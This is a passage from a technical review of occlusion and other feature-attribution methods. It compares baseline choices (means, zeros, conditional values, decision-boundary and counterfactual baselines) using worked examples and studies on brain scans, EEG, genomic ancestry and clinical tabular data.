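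The agreement between mean replacement and shuffling depends on the model's weights being right. Suppose a standardised feature that is unrelated to the others has a true weight of 0.2, but a small training set led the model to give it 0.5. Replacing the feature with its mean lowers the squared error by 0.05, because the model predicts better without the feature than with an exaggerated weight on it. Shuffling it raises the error by 0.20. A second such feature, with a correct weight of 0.25, would rank above the first by mean replacement, which raises the error by 0.06, but below it by shuffling, which raises the error by 0.125. Calculating both scores may therefore help an analyst who suspects overfitting.

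### Why curves and interactions separate the rankings

A correctly specified model can also give two different rankings if an effect is curved. Let the output be 1.6 z₁ + z₂², where both features are standard normal.

| Feature | Rise after mean replacement | Rise after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| z₁, a straight-line effect | 2.56 | 5.12 |
| z₂, a curved effect | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Mean replacement ranks the curved feature first, while shuffling ranks it second. In a model that adds up separate effects, a feature's shuffling score is twice the variance of its effect. Its mean-replacement score is the variance plus the square of the gap between the average output and the output for the average input. For z₂², the variance is 2 and the gap is 1, so the mean-replacement score is 3. A linear effect has no gap. Mean replacement therefore gives extra weight to features such as body temperature, for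 which the risk at the average value is much lower than the average risk across patients.

Interactions can have the same result. If the output contains z₁ × z₂ and these features are uncorrelated, shuffling z₁ produces twice the rise that mean replacement does, just as in a linear model. If their correlation is 0.8, the rises are 2.28 for mean replacement and 3.28 for shuffling. An unrelated feature with a weight of 1.41 would get 2 and 4, so it would rank below z₁ by mean replacement and above it by shuffling. Correlated features tend to be extreme in the same patients, which makes some of their products large. Setting z₁ to its mean removes these products, while shuffling replaces them with products of unrelated values, some of which are also large.

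### A benchmark on brain scans

These examples show that rankings can differ, but they don't show which kind of method best describes a real network. In *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023) tested nine methods on networks that infer what a person is doing or feeling from a brain scan. The first dataset covered 44 people moving their hands, feet or tongue, the second covered 44 people looking at pictures during a memory task, and the third covered 58 people who felt painful heat or thought about a break-up. The team trained ten networks on each dataset, which reached average accuracies of 96.2%, 77.8% and 89.3% respectively on people not in the training data.

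The study used occlusion to test the nine methods, not as one of them. The team ranked the voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan, by their attributions. They then set the highest-ranked voxels to zero, up to half the brain, and recorded when the network's accuracy first fell to chance. A faithful method should identify the voxels the network relies on, so accuracy should fall to chance early. The team also compared the attribution maps with a standard statistical analysis of the same scans and with a meta-analysis of earlier brain studies.

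| Methods | Faithful to the network? | Similar to other evidence about the brain? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, DeepLIFT SHAP, integrated gradients, LRP, gradient × input | Yes | No |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM | No | Yes |

The methods in the second row are all variants of the gradient. SmoothGrad, for instance, averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

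Thomas and colleagues attribute the complete split to redundancy. Neighbouring voxels tend to be active together, and a network can identify a mental state from only some of them. A faithful map shows just those voxels, while a brain researcher wants to see the whole active region. They recommend DeepLIFT SHAP for understanding a network and gradient variants for learning about the brain. A doctor who judges an attribution by whether it matches medical knowledge could therefore prefer the less faithful method.

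The most relevant comparison for occlusion is between the gradient and gradient × input. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the voxel's value, which turns a measure of sensitivity into a contribution relative to zero. It also keeps the gradient's sign, whereas the team's plain gradient method used absolute values. Gradient × input was faithful and the plain gradient was not, but we can't tell from the benchmark how much of that gap comes from the multiplication alone.

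However, the test removed voxels by setting them to zero, which may favour methods that measure contributions from zero. There are proofs that the best method can change with the test's baseline. Zero wasn't the average scan, and in the movement and memory datasets it roughly meant no difference in activity from the rest periods. Thomas and colleagues also saw accuracy fall below chance in places, perhaps because a partly zeroed scan consistently resembled a different mental state.

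### How closely do rankings agree on clinical data?

Studies usually measure agreement by a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that a disagreement is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline and other settings. That seems slightly too strict. Occlusion and Shapley values with the same baseline must agree if the model simply adds up the separate effects of its inputs, so a clear difference between them is evidence that the inputs interact.

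In *EEGDecoder-x*, Suffian, Mammone and colleagues (2026) compared occlusion with a gradient-based method on scalp electrical recordings. Their network distinguished 12 people with Alzheimer's disease, 12 with Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (a rare and rapid dementia) and 12 healthy people. For occlusion, they replaced short stretches of one channel with the mean value. The median correlation between the two methods' rankings of the 19 channels was 0.588 for Alzheimer's disease, 0.589 for Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease and 0.310 for healthy people. The team suggests that healthy recordings have no consistent pattern that the methods could detect.

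These numbers are weaker evidence about gradients than they appear to be, because the team combined the gradients across channels, so the gradients show only which moments mattered. Channel importance came from attention weights, which the network uses to amplify some channels and dampen others. If the team multiplied the gradients by these weights, as seems likely, the channel ranking within a recording depends entirely on the weights. The very small p-values also exaggerate the certainty, because the team treated up to 40 five-second segments from one person as independent.

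Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, used similar recordings from 70 people with depression and 70 without. They standardised each channel using the training data and occluded quarter-second stretches by setting them to zero. They also ran integrated gradients, permutation importance, DeepSHAP and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM is a gradient method, which they supplemented with gradient × input to score individual channels.

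They report Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of channels two methods put in the same order. Integrated gradients and permutation importance had a tau of 0.89, so they disagreed on the order of about 9 of the 171 pairs. DeepSHAP had a tau of only 0.36 to 0.44 with the other methods, including occlusion, so it ordered roughly 50 pairs differently from each of them.

Šarčević and Frid attribute the gap to the different assumptions behind Shapley-based methods. The baselines also differed, with DeepSHAP comparing each recording with 40 real ones and occlusion using zeros. After standardisation, a zero baseline is a flat line at the channel's average, not the "complete signal absence" that Šarčević and Frid describe. The baseline is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because permutation importance also substitutes real signals and still agreed closely with integrated gradients.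 Running DeepSHAP with a single flat baseline would help separate the two explanations.

Šarčević and Frid's correlations can't be compared directly with those of Suffian and colleagues, who ranked the channels separately for every five-second segment. Šarčević and Frid averaged absolute attributions over time, people and five trained networks before ranking the channels. This averaging removes much of the variation between cases, so two methods can agree well on which channels matter overall and still disagree about a particular patient.

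On tabular patient data, *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* found much weaker agreement, though it did not include occlusion. It ranked 12 features with SHAP, permutation importance and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction. The correlation was −0.46 between SHAP and permutation importance, 0.24 between SHAP and LIME, and 0.15 between permutation importance and LIME. One feature ranked first under one method and last under another.

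None of the three correlations was statistically significant, which the paper attributes partly to the small number of features. But a correlation of −0.46 across 12 features has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.8 to 0.2, so the result is compatible with no relationship between the SHAP and permutation rankings but hard to reconcile with close agreement.

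## Is the average input neutral, and what can replace it?

In the depression study, DeepSHAP compared each recording with 40 real ones, while occlusion compared it with a flat line at the average. Analysts often choose the average because it seems neutral, but a baseline can be neutral in three different senses:

- It is typical of the data, so many real cases have similar values.
- It is uninformative to the model, so the output favours neither answer.
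- It is realistic beside the features left in place, so a real case could combine these values.

The mean may have only the first property. The invented hospital model computes a raw score of −1 + 0.6 × age + 0.4 × enzyme, so a patient who is average on both normalised features scores −1, which corresponds to a 27% risk of complications. With a 50% threshold, the model clearly predicts no complications for this patient. An ancestry model in the next section also gives near-average inputs a definite label.

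### When an average weight is implausible

Suppose that adults in a dataset have an average height of 170 cm and an average weight of 70 kg, with standard deviations of 10 cm and 15 kg. Both follow bell curves, and their correlation is 0.8. One patient is 195 cm tall and weighs 90 kg.

Occluding weight with its mean gives the model a patient who is 195 cm tall and weighs 70 kg. People of that height weigh 100 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 9 kg, so 70 kg is more than three standard deviations below their mean. The patient's body mass index drops from a healthy 23.7 to 18.4, which is underweight.

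If the model has learned that underweight patients are at higher risk, replacing a tall patient's healthy weight with the average weight raises the predicted risk, so the healthy weight gets a negative score. This score is correct as a comparison with a very thin person of the same height, but a doctor who reads "compared with the average" would probably picture someone of average build.

The two averages are realistic together, since 170 cm and 70 kg give a body mass index of 24.2. The problem arises because occlusion combines one average value with the patient's other values. The analyst therefore has to check that the altered inputs are plausible, as well as the baseline.

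Unrealistic inputs also make deception easier. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack on two other perturbation methods. A developer trains a model to discriminate on realistic inputs but behave fairly on the unrealistic ones the methods create, which makes the explanations look fair.

The main alternatives to the mean differ in the comparison they make and in their cost.

| Replacement for weight | Question | Extra cost |
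|---|---|---|
| Weights of randomly chosen patients | How does this weight compare with other patients' weights? | One model run per sampled weight |
| Weights of patients with similar other features | Is this weight unusual for someone like this? | Modelling how the features vary together |
| Weight of a patient about whom the model is undecided | What took this patient past the decision threshold? | A search for such a patient |
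| Weight of a healthy version of the same patient | What separates this patient from a healthy one? | A generator of realistic patients |
| None, after retraining without weight | What could a model predict without weight? | A new model for each feature |
| A marker for "unknown" | What would the model predict if nobody had measured weight? | Training with hidden values |

### How image researchers moved beyond a single colour

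*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* examined several alternatives in 2020, using integrated gradients on photographs. A baseline of one colour gives no importance to pixels of that colour. Using the image that differs most from the photograph solves this, but that image contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy contains less, but gives more importance to pixels that differ from their neighbours. Random noise avoids both problems, but some noise pixels match the photograph by chance, so the analyst has to average over many noise images. The last alternative was to average over training images.

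The study tested these baselines on 1,000 images by removing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how fast the output fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did as well as those two when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that the test favours baselines that resemble its removal method.

The study did not name a best baseline. Sarpong and Commey cite it when they call a zero baseline "almost always wrong for image inputs", which is a firmer conclusion than the study reached.

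### Borrowing values from other patients

For tabular data, the equivalent of using training images is to replace the patient's weight with the weights of 100 real patients and average the outputs. Each weight is then real, but its combination with the patient's other features may not be realistic. In the example, half the sampled weights would be below 70 kg, which is even less plausible than the mean for someone 195 cm tall. Only about a fifth would be between 82 and 118 kg, the range that covers 95% of people of that height.

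The analyst can instead draw weights only from people of the patient's height. Suppose a model's output is weight in standard deviations from the mean, and this patient's output is 1.33. Weights drawn from the whole population give an average output of 0, so the patient's weight scores +1.33. Weights drawn from people of the patient's height give an average output of 2, so the patient's weight scores −0.67. Both scores are correct, because the patient is heavier than most people but light for their height.

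This model ignores height, yet some methods give height credit when they use such conditional values.

| Method and replacement values | Height | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, mean or random values | 0 | 1.33 |
| Occlusion, values typical given the other feature | 0 | −0.67 |
| Shapley, mean or random values | 0 | 1.33 |
| Shapley, values typical given the other feature | 1.00 | 0.33 |

A Shapley value also includes the case where height is present and weight is absent. In that case, knowing that the patient is tall raises the expected weight, and so the expected output, by 2, and height gets half of that. Occlusion removes height only while weight is in place, so a feature the model ignores always scores zero. The credit for height would be misleading in a description of how the model works, but it could help someone who wants to know whether the output is related to height through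 other features.

### How to estimate conditional values

Few datasets contain many people who match a patient on every other feature, so analysts have to estimate what such people would look like. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) compares several approaches. Some generate replacement values, for example by drawing from similar training cases or from a fitted bell curve. Others train a second model to predict the first model's output from the remaining features, which gives the average output directly.

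One of their datasets describes abalone, a shellfish, by seven measurements with an average correlation of 0.89. They scored each approach by the squared difference between the model's full prediction and the estimate from a subset of features. Sampling as if the features were independent gave an error of 8.68, compared with 1.14 for the best approach. On diabetes data with an average correlation of 0.35, the errors were 0.196 and 0.125. This measure favours approaches that take correlations into account, so it does not show that random sampling is a bad way to compare a patient with the whole population.

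Conditional values are slow to compute for Shapley methods, which need an estimate for nearly every subset of features. With 14 features there are 16,384 subsets, and the more accurate runs of one of the faster approaches took almost three days. Occlusion removes one feature at a time, so it would need only 14 of these estimates, which would probably take minutes.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses a simpler method in its tests on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection. It draws replacement values from real states within a fixed distance of the case. This keeps the combinations realistic, but if the distance includes the variable being replaced, the replacement is always close to the original value, so the score measures the effect of a small change, as a gradient does.

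### Finding a patient about whom the model is undecided

If a hospital uses a prediction to decide whether to admit someone, the most useful comparison may be with a patient at the threshold for admission. Izzo and colleagues call the output at a decision threshold neutral, and their method searches for an input that produces it.

Usually, many inputs give a neutral output. In the hospital model, an old patient with a low enzyme level and a young patient with a high one can both have a 50% risk. To choose one neutral input, Izzo and colleagues put every feature at the same percentile p, or at 1 − p if higher values of that feature lower the output. They start at p = 0, where the output is lowest, and increase p until the output is neutral. If age and enzyme level follow bell curves, the search ends at the 84th percentile, with a 60-year-old whose enzyme level is one standard deviation above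 average.

Morasso and colleagues also want a baseline on the decision boundary, where the model gives both classes a probability of 0.5, but they choose a different point for each case. Their ideal baseline lies within the range of the real data and is the boundary point closest to the case. They search for it as follows:

1. Start from a real case and compute the model's probability.
2. Pick a random case from the class opposite to the current prediction and move towards it, taking larger steps when the probability is further from 0.5.
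3. Recompute the probability and repeat with a new target until it is close enough to 0.5.
4. Collect many boundary points in this way and choose the one closest to the case.

The next table applies both ideas to the 70-year-old patient from the first section, whose enzyme level is one standard deviation above average and whose raw score is 0.6.

| Baseline | Age, enzyme level (standardised) | Risk at the baseline | Age score | Enzyme score |
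|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0, 0 | 27% | 1.20 | 0.40 |
| Same percentile for every feature | 1, 1 | 50% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Closest point on the boundary | 1.31, 0.54 | 50% | 0.42 | 0.18 |

With either undecided baseline, the scores add up to the patient's raw score, because a 50% risk corresponds to a raw score of zero. These scores explain why the patient is above the threshold, while those in the first row explain why the patient's risk is higher than the average patient's.

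This sum works because the raw score is linear. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a single baseline always add up to the difference between the prediction and the output at the baseline, so a baseline where the model outputs 50% suits them well. But occlusion never runs the model on the whole baseline. If the model contains interactions, replacing one feature with its baseline value may leave the output far from 50%.

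### What undecided baselines leave unsolved

Izzo and colleagues prove that their baseline exists for single-layer networks with continuous features, so the proof does not cover yes/no columns. For deeper networks, they treat each neuron as a small network of its own and search backwards from the output. Morasso and colleagues overlook this extension when they describe the method as limited to single-layer networks. However, the search time grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. The extension also produces many baselines, so ordinary occlusion, which needs one replacement value per feature, could not use them directly.

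A patient for whom the model's output is neutral may also be unrealistic. If risk rises with weight and falls with height, raising weight to the 84th percentile means lowering height to the 16th, although the two normally rise together.

Izzo and colleagues tested their neutral baseline with Shapley values on 100 synthetic datasets and a sample of credit-card customers. As they removed features, only the neutral baseline brought the model's confidence steadily down to zero on all the data. They probably removed features by switching them to the baseline under test. If so, the neutral baseline was guaranteed to end at zero, because it is designed to give zero confidence. In a second test, they replaced the top-ranked features with their averages and retrained the model. The neutral baseline performed best on the credit-card data, but averaging over real cases did better on the synthetic data.

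The search by Morasso and colleagues works on deeper networks. They show that its steps have zero length only at the boundary, but this doesn't prove that the search gets there, because an optional setting shrinks the steps over time and could stall it on the way. Moving between two real patients can also produce fractions in yes/no columns.

When the baseline is the closest boundary point, a linear model's importance scores are proportional to its squared weights, so age gets 69% of the raw score for every patient, whatever their age. Every importance score also has the same sign as the raw score. Morasso and colleagues see the positive scores as an advantage and recommend examining the distance from the baseline separately to find each feature's direction. Even so, the ranking reflects the model more than the patient. It also depends on the units, because rescaling a feature changes which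 boundary point is closest.

They tested the approach only with integrated gradients and only on synthetic data. In two-feature examples, it found the same boundary as an established method that computes it exactly.

### Comparing a patient with a healthy version of themselves

Medical images show why an uninformative baseline may not be enough. Some diseases appear as the absence of a normal pattern, such as missing pressure waves in the oesophagus. An all-zero baseline can match the diseased area and give it no importance. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, propose a stricter standard called semantic missingness, which has three conditions:

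- The model finds almost no evidence of the disease in the baseline.
- The baseline is a realistic medical image.
- It is close to the patient's own image.

A healthy version of the patient's image, known as a counterfactual, can meet all three. The team generated such images in two ways. A variational autoencoder compressed the image into a short code, shifted the code towards "healthy" using the classifier's feedback, and turned it back into an image. A diffusion model added noise to the image, then removed the noise while steering the result towards a healthy image.

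They used these images as baselines for integrated gradients on three datasets and measured the percentage of attribution that fell outside the area marked as diseased, where lower is better.

| Baseline | Oesophageal pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Random training images | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Mean of healthy images | 81% | 91% | 83% |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |
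| Healthy version, autoencoder | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The healthy versions did best on all three datasets, although most of the attribution was still outside the marked area. The mean of healthy images did much worse than zeros on brain scans, perhaps because an average of many brains doesn't match any one patient's anatomy.

These results show that the maps agree better with medical annotations, but not that they describe the classifier correctly. Geiger and colleagues also tried deletion tests, but did not rely on them. A map restricted to the marked area should have done well on those tests, but did not on any dataset. Either the classifiers used information from outside that area, or the replaced pixels disturbed them.

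The result also depends heavily on the generator. A pixel that the generator leaves unchanged gets no attribution, even if the classifier relies on it. For example, if a classifier had learned to recognise a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, the label would get no attribution from a generator that changed only the lungs.

With tabular data, an analyst could replace one measurement at a time with its value in the healthy version. But the other measurements would still come from a sick patient, so occlusion could again create an implausible combination. Each patient would also have a different baseline, which would make averages over many patients harder to interpret.

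### Changing the model instead of the baseline

Retraining without a feature needs no baseline, but the new model can rely more on correlated features, so a feature that the original model depended on may seem unimportant. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* links this problem to a wider debate about whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data".

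In the height and weight example, a well-trained model without access to weight would predict 2 for the tall patient. The difference from the original output is −0.67, the same as when weight is replaced with values typical of the patient's height. Retraining without a feature is therefore another way to estimate conditional values.

Training one model that can handle any missing feature takes less computation. *SHIFT* (2026), which predicts survival from genomic data, hides a random number of each patient's features in every round of training, up to half of them by default. The model learns to predict from the remaining features and needs no filled-in values when data are missing later. An analyst could then occlude a feature by marking it as missing.

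If the original model must stay unchanged, the analyst can train a second model to imitate it with some features hidden. *InstaSHAP* (2025) includes this option in its overview of removal methods. The second model may imitate the original imperfectly, and its errors then affect the scores.

### Can models that accept missing values solve the problem?

Many models for tabular data accept missing values. *TIME* (2025) notes that decision trees can handle them and that some neural networks fill them with an average internal representation or use information from similar cases. *Imputation-free Learning of Tabular Data with Missing Values using Incremental Feature Partitions* (2025) describes a network that learns only from the observed values and needs no placeholder. This seems ideal for occlusion because the analyst could leave the feature out.

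But a model can accept a missing value without responding to it sensibly. Olsen and Christensen tested this with TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets, which makes predictions for a new table without further training. They used it to estimate another model's average output on the abalone data when some features were unknown.

| How TabPFN handled the unknown features | Error |
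|---|---|
| They were absent from the whole table | 1.14 |
| They were marked as missing only in the new cases | 6.50 |
| They were marked as missing in the example cases too | 1.19 |

Olsen and Christensen suggest that TabPFN's pre-training data rarely included entire columns of missing values. They tested versions 2 and 2.5, and the newer version described in *TabPFN-3* (2026) may behave differently.

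Sridhar and colleagues found a similar problem in XGBoost, a popular program for building decision trees. They measured how far the mix of predicted classes shifted when they removed features at random. On two of three medical datasets, XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values made the shift larger. Retraining with features hidden reduced it to less than 0.01 on all three. Applying a fitted linear correction to the model's outputs did the same on at least one dataset, with much less computation and no change to the model itself.

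They removed up to 90% of the features at once and reported that the problem grows with the share removed. Occlusion removes only one feature at a time, so the shift should usually be smaller.

The reason a value is missing also matters, because a model may have learned that untested patients tend to be healthier. Hiding values at random teaches the model what to predict when a result is missing for no particular reason. If both kinds of missing value share the same marker, the model will learn a mixture of the two.

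### Should the baseline suit the model or the question?

Some researchers believe a baseline has to be neutral to the model. Morasso and colleagues treat this as part of the definition, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with a neutral prediction. They reason that a baseline represents the absence of evidence, so an input that already points to one class is a biased starting point. For example, scores measured from the average hospital patient start from a 27% risk and include whatever makes that patient low-risk.

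Others think the choice depends on what the user wants to know. Sarpong and Commey argue that scores should change with the baseline, because changing the baseline changes the question being answered. In their view, this is a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their scores as the only correct ones. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* likewise presents its alternative baselines as different rather than better.

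The second position is more convincing for occlusion, partly because occlusion never uses the model's output at the full baseline. Models that predict a quantity, such as length of stay in hospital, also have no natural point of indecision, and Izzo and colleagues left them for future work.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Izzo and colleagues let the user choose the neutral output. If the hospital admits patients at a 20% risk instead of 50%, their baseline moves from the 84th percentile to the 35th, and the comparison patient is about 46 years old instead of 60. Their method is good for the specific question of why a patient is on one side of a threshold.

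However, a baseline can fit the question and still produce an implausible input. If a doctor asks how an average weight would affect a tall patient's risk, a body weight of 70 kg matches the wording but gives the model an implausible patient. The analyst would do better to use the average weight for the patient's height and say so.

### What should researchers report?

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, which they describe as a suggestion rather than an agreed standard. The table shows how a researcher might complete it for the hospital model with a mean baseline.

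| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | Logistic model of complications; raw risk score for one patient |
| 2. Features and display | Age and enzyme level, one column each; signed scores |
| 3. Baseline | Training-set means, including an age of 50 |
| 4. Meaning of absence | One fixed value replaces the feature |
| 5. Path or combinations of features | One feature removed at a time, with the other in place |
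| 6. Mathematical guarantees | Scores add up for this linear output, but not for models with interactions |
| 7. Approximation | None; the calculation is exact |
| 8. Sanity check | Change in the scores after randomising the model's weights |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Implausible patients if age and enzyme level are strongly correlated |

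For standardised data, the third item on the checklist needs to include the original baseline values and the group they came from, although "zero" or "mean" alone is enough to satisfy the checklist.

Someone who can use a model only through an interface may be unable to complete the eighth item, because both suggested sanity checks require changing the model's weights or retraining it on shuffled labels. They can still report how often the altered inputs were implausible, for instance by counting the patients whose body mass index fell outside the range in the training data after the replacement.

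## What have comparisons of baselines found, and can they show which is best?

Some researchers compare baselines by checking whether the ranking of features changes, and others by testing how well the scores from each baseline describe the model. Most of this work uses attribution methods other than occlusion, but one medical study compared zero and the mean as baselines for occlusion.

### Zero or the mean for heart signals?

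In *Occlusion-Based Explanations in Deep Recurrent Models for Biomedical Signals*, Resta, Monreale and Bacciu (2021) trained three networks for each of three tasks. The first task was to estimate a patient's arterial blood pressure from an electrocardiogram (ECG) and a fingertip light sensor (PPG). The second was to use an ECG and a breathing signal to predict the chest vibrations that accompany heartbeats. For these two tasks, they replaced one whole input signal at a time with zeros or with its mean over the dataset, and measured the mean absolute error of the predictions.

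Resta and colleagues list smoothing, removing faulty recordings and shortening the signals among their preprocessing steps for these two tasks, but not centring or standardisation. Centring the signals first would have made the two replacements identical. The table shows how much each replacement raised the error of the blood-pressure networks.

| Network and data | ECG set to zero | PPG set to zero | ECG set to mean | PPG set to mean |
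|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, validation | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.07 | 3.15 |
| Recurrent, test | 1.33 | 2.38 | 1.20 | 2.17 |
| Convolutional-recurrent, validation | 2.36 | −0.29 | 2.26 | −0.24 |
| Convolutional-recurrent, test | 1.81 | 0.83 | 1.89 | 0.41 |
| Autoencoder, validation | 1.93 | 2.44 | 1.97 | 2.34 |
| Autoencoder, test | 2.10 | 2.60 | 1.99 | 2.64 |

Resta and colleagues conclude that the most important signal is the same whichever baseline value they use. This holds in five rows, but in the first row the ECG ranks first with zeros and the PPG ranks first with the mean. The reversal is weak because the ECG leads by only 0.10 with zeros.

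Across both tasks, switching between zero and the mean changed the order in 1 of 12 comparisons. Switching between validation and test data changed it in 3 of 12, so the choice of recordings affected the order more than the choice of baseline did. The baseline could still change the size of a score a lot. For the autoencoder that predicted chest vibrations, replacing the ECG with zeros raised the validation error by 1.10, twice as much as replacing it with the mean.

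The last three networks classified single heartbeats as healthy or diseased from 187 ECG readings. Replacing 25 readings at a time with zeros lowered test accuracy by 11 to 14 percentage points, while replacing them with the mean lowered it by 8 to 12. With windows of 125 readings, the results for zeros and the mean were within about a point of each other.

This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who has used zero on uncentred signals. But two signals give only one pair to rank, whereas a table with 60 columns gives 1,770. The paper also doesn't report the signals' means, and if they were close to zero, the two replacements were nearly the same.

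The replacement value made a clearer difference in *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020), which covered segments of photographs in eight ways. Six used a single colour for every segment, one used a random colour for each segment, and one used each segment's own mean colour. The segment's own mean hid the least information, and the gap grew as the segments became smaller. A small segment is often almost one colour, so painting it with its mean hardly changes it. This result doesn't count against using a training-set mean, which is the same for every image.

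### Which baselines did well on standardised tables?

Haug and colleagues compared baselines on five tabular datasets with 11 to 561 features, covering physical activity, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam and reoffending. They standardised the continuous features and tested integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP (another method that approximates Shapley values). They did not test occlusion.

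They replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured the fall in the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. A steep fall suggests that the attribution found features the model needs.

| Baseline | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same fixed value for every case | Good |
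| Expectation | Averages over a sample of training cases | Good |
| Gaussian | Adds bell-curve noise to the case's own values | Good |
| Blurred | Smooths each value with those in neighbouring columns | Good |
| Uniform | Draws values evenly from each feature's range | Poor |
| Maximum distance | Uses the training case that differs most | Poor |

Haug and colleagues suggest that the two poor baselines produce values unlike the real data. An even draw spreads values across the whole range, whereas most real values cluster in part of it, and the most distant case may be an outlier. They found no baseline that was best everywhere, and on the fraud data, where 99.8% of cases belonged to one class, all the baselines did equally well.

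If the constant was zero, their main example, it was also the mean of every standardised column, so its good result indirectly supports a mean baseline. But the Gaussian baseline did about as well, even though it is centred on the case itself and so measures the response to small disturbances rather than the difference from the average. The test can therefore show that both baselines find influential features, but not which comparison a user needs.

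The result also depends on how the network handles noise. Haug and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer because deeper networks tend to dampen noise in their inputs, which would have hidden the differences they wanted to measure. They also warn that this kind of test ignores interactions.

### Seven baselines for a genetic-ancestry model

Rochefort-Boulanger, Scicluna and colleagues (2026) compared baselines in more detail in *A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction*. They trained networks to assign 2,322 people to one of 24 populations, using 229,986 positions in the genome where people commonly differ by one DNA letter. The input for each position was the number of copies of the non-reference letter (0, 1 or 2), standardised using the training set. They split the data into five parts and repeated the training three times, which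 gave 15 models.

One study compared three single baselines and four sets of 96 genomes. For each set, it averaged the scores computed against every genome. It used DeepLIFT because perturbation methods take too much computation. Occlusion, for example, would need about 230,000 model runs for each person.

To test the scores, the team corrupted a growing share of each person's positions and plotted the models' accuracy. They summarised each curve by the area under it:

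- The ordered area comes from corrupting the highest-scoring positions first. It should be small, because accuracy should collapse early if the scores are right.
- The reversed area comes from corrupting the lowest-scoring positions first. It should be large, because accuracy should hold up for longer.

Corrupting positions in random order gave an area of 0.481. The table shows both areas for two kinds of corruption. Shuffling exchanges values between people in the test set, and nearest-neighbour replacement copies values from the most genetically similar person in the other data.

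| Baseline | Shuffling: ordered, reversed | Nearest neighbour: ordered, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Average genotype | 0.039, 0.877 | 0.039, 0.840 |
| Reference genome, all zeros before standardisation | 0.049, 0.871 | 0.046, 0.753 |
| Real person with the most uncertain prediction | 0.048, 0.875 | 0.045, 0.796 |
| 96 random people | 0.040, 0.877 | 0.038, 0.839 |
| 96 genomes with 0, 1 and 2 equally likely | 0.055, 0.873 | 0.051, 0.779 |
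| 96 genomes drawn from overall frequencies | 0.040, 0.877 | 0.039, 0.839 |
| 96 genomes drawn from each population's frequencies | 0.040, 0.877 | 0.038, 0.839 |

The average genotype was the best single baseline and matched the best sets of baselines, which take far more computation. The differences in ordered area were small, with a standard deviation across models of 0.006 to 0.008. The reversed areas under nearest-neighbour replacement separated the baselines more clearly. The attribution method mattered much more than the baseline, since plain gradients had an ordered area of 0.201 under shuffling.

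If the networks were linear, most of the pattern in the table would be expected. In a linear model, averaging the scores over 96 genomes gives the same result as using the average of those genomes as a single baseline. Three of the sets have averages close to the average genotype, and they give almost the same results as it does. The set with equally likely values averages 1 at every position, which is far from the true average at many positions. The networks aren't linear, but the similarity suggests that the average of a set mattered more here than the variety within it.

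The networks' training may also have helped the average genotype perform well as a baseline. The team used dropout, which hid a random 99.5% of the positions during training and left about 1,150 visible at a time. Dropout normally sets hidden inputs to zero, which is the average after standardisation. If it did so here, the networks had learned to treat the average as "unknown", as in the training methods that hide features on purpose. A network trained without dropout might give less sensible outputs for the same baseline.

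### The best-scoring baseline was not neutral

Most of the 15 models classified inputs close to the average genotype as Puerto Rican. The average genotype was therefore a poor choice by the standard that a baseline should favour no answer. A baseline taken from the real person with the most uncertain prediction came closer to that standard, but did worse on all four measures. Rochefort-Boulanger and colleagues conclude that the usual criteria from image research did not identify the most effective baselines for their data.

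They suggest that the models use "Puerto Rican" as a default when there is no strong evidence for another population. People in this group have mixed ancestry, and the models seem to identify them mainly by ruling out other populations.

DeepLIFT's scores add up to the difference between the output for a person and the output at the baseline, so if the baseline already has a high output for "Puerto Rican", there is little left to explain when a Puerto Rican person gets that label. Puerto Ricans did have the average score closest to zero for their own label of all the populations. A user who concluded from this that genetic evidence played no part in the prediction would be overlooking the baseline's output.

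### Why does a test favour its own baseline?

The team also corrupted positions by replacing them with values from each of the three single baselines. Each baseline did best when the test used it as the replacement. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found a similar advantage for blurred baselines.

The invented risk model shows why this happens. The model outputs 4.6 for a patient with a blood pressure of 140 and a creatinine level of 1.8. Occlusion with a mean baseline ranks creatinine first (0.8 against 0.2), while occlusion with a literal zero ranks blood pressure first (2.8 against 1.8). A deletion test replaces the features in the order given by each ranking and averages the output after the first and second replacements. A lower average counts as better.

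| Order of removal | Test replaces values with means | Test replaces values with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine first, from the mean baseline | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Blood pressure first, from the zero baseline | 4.0 | 0.9 |

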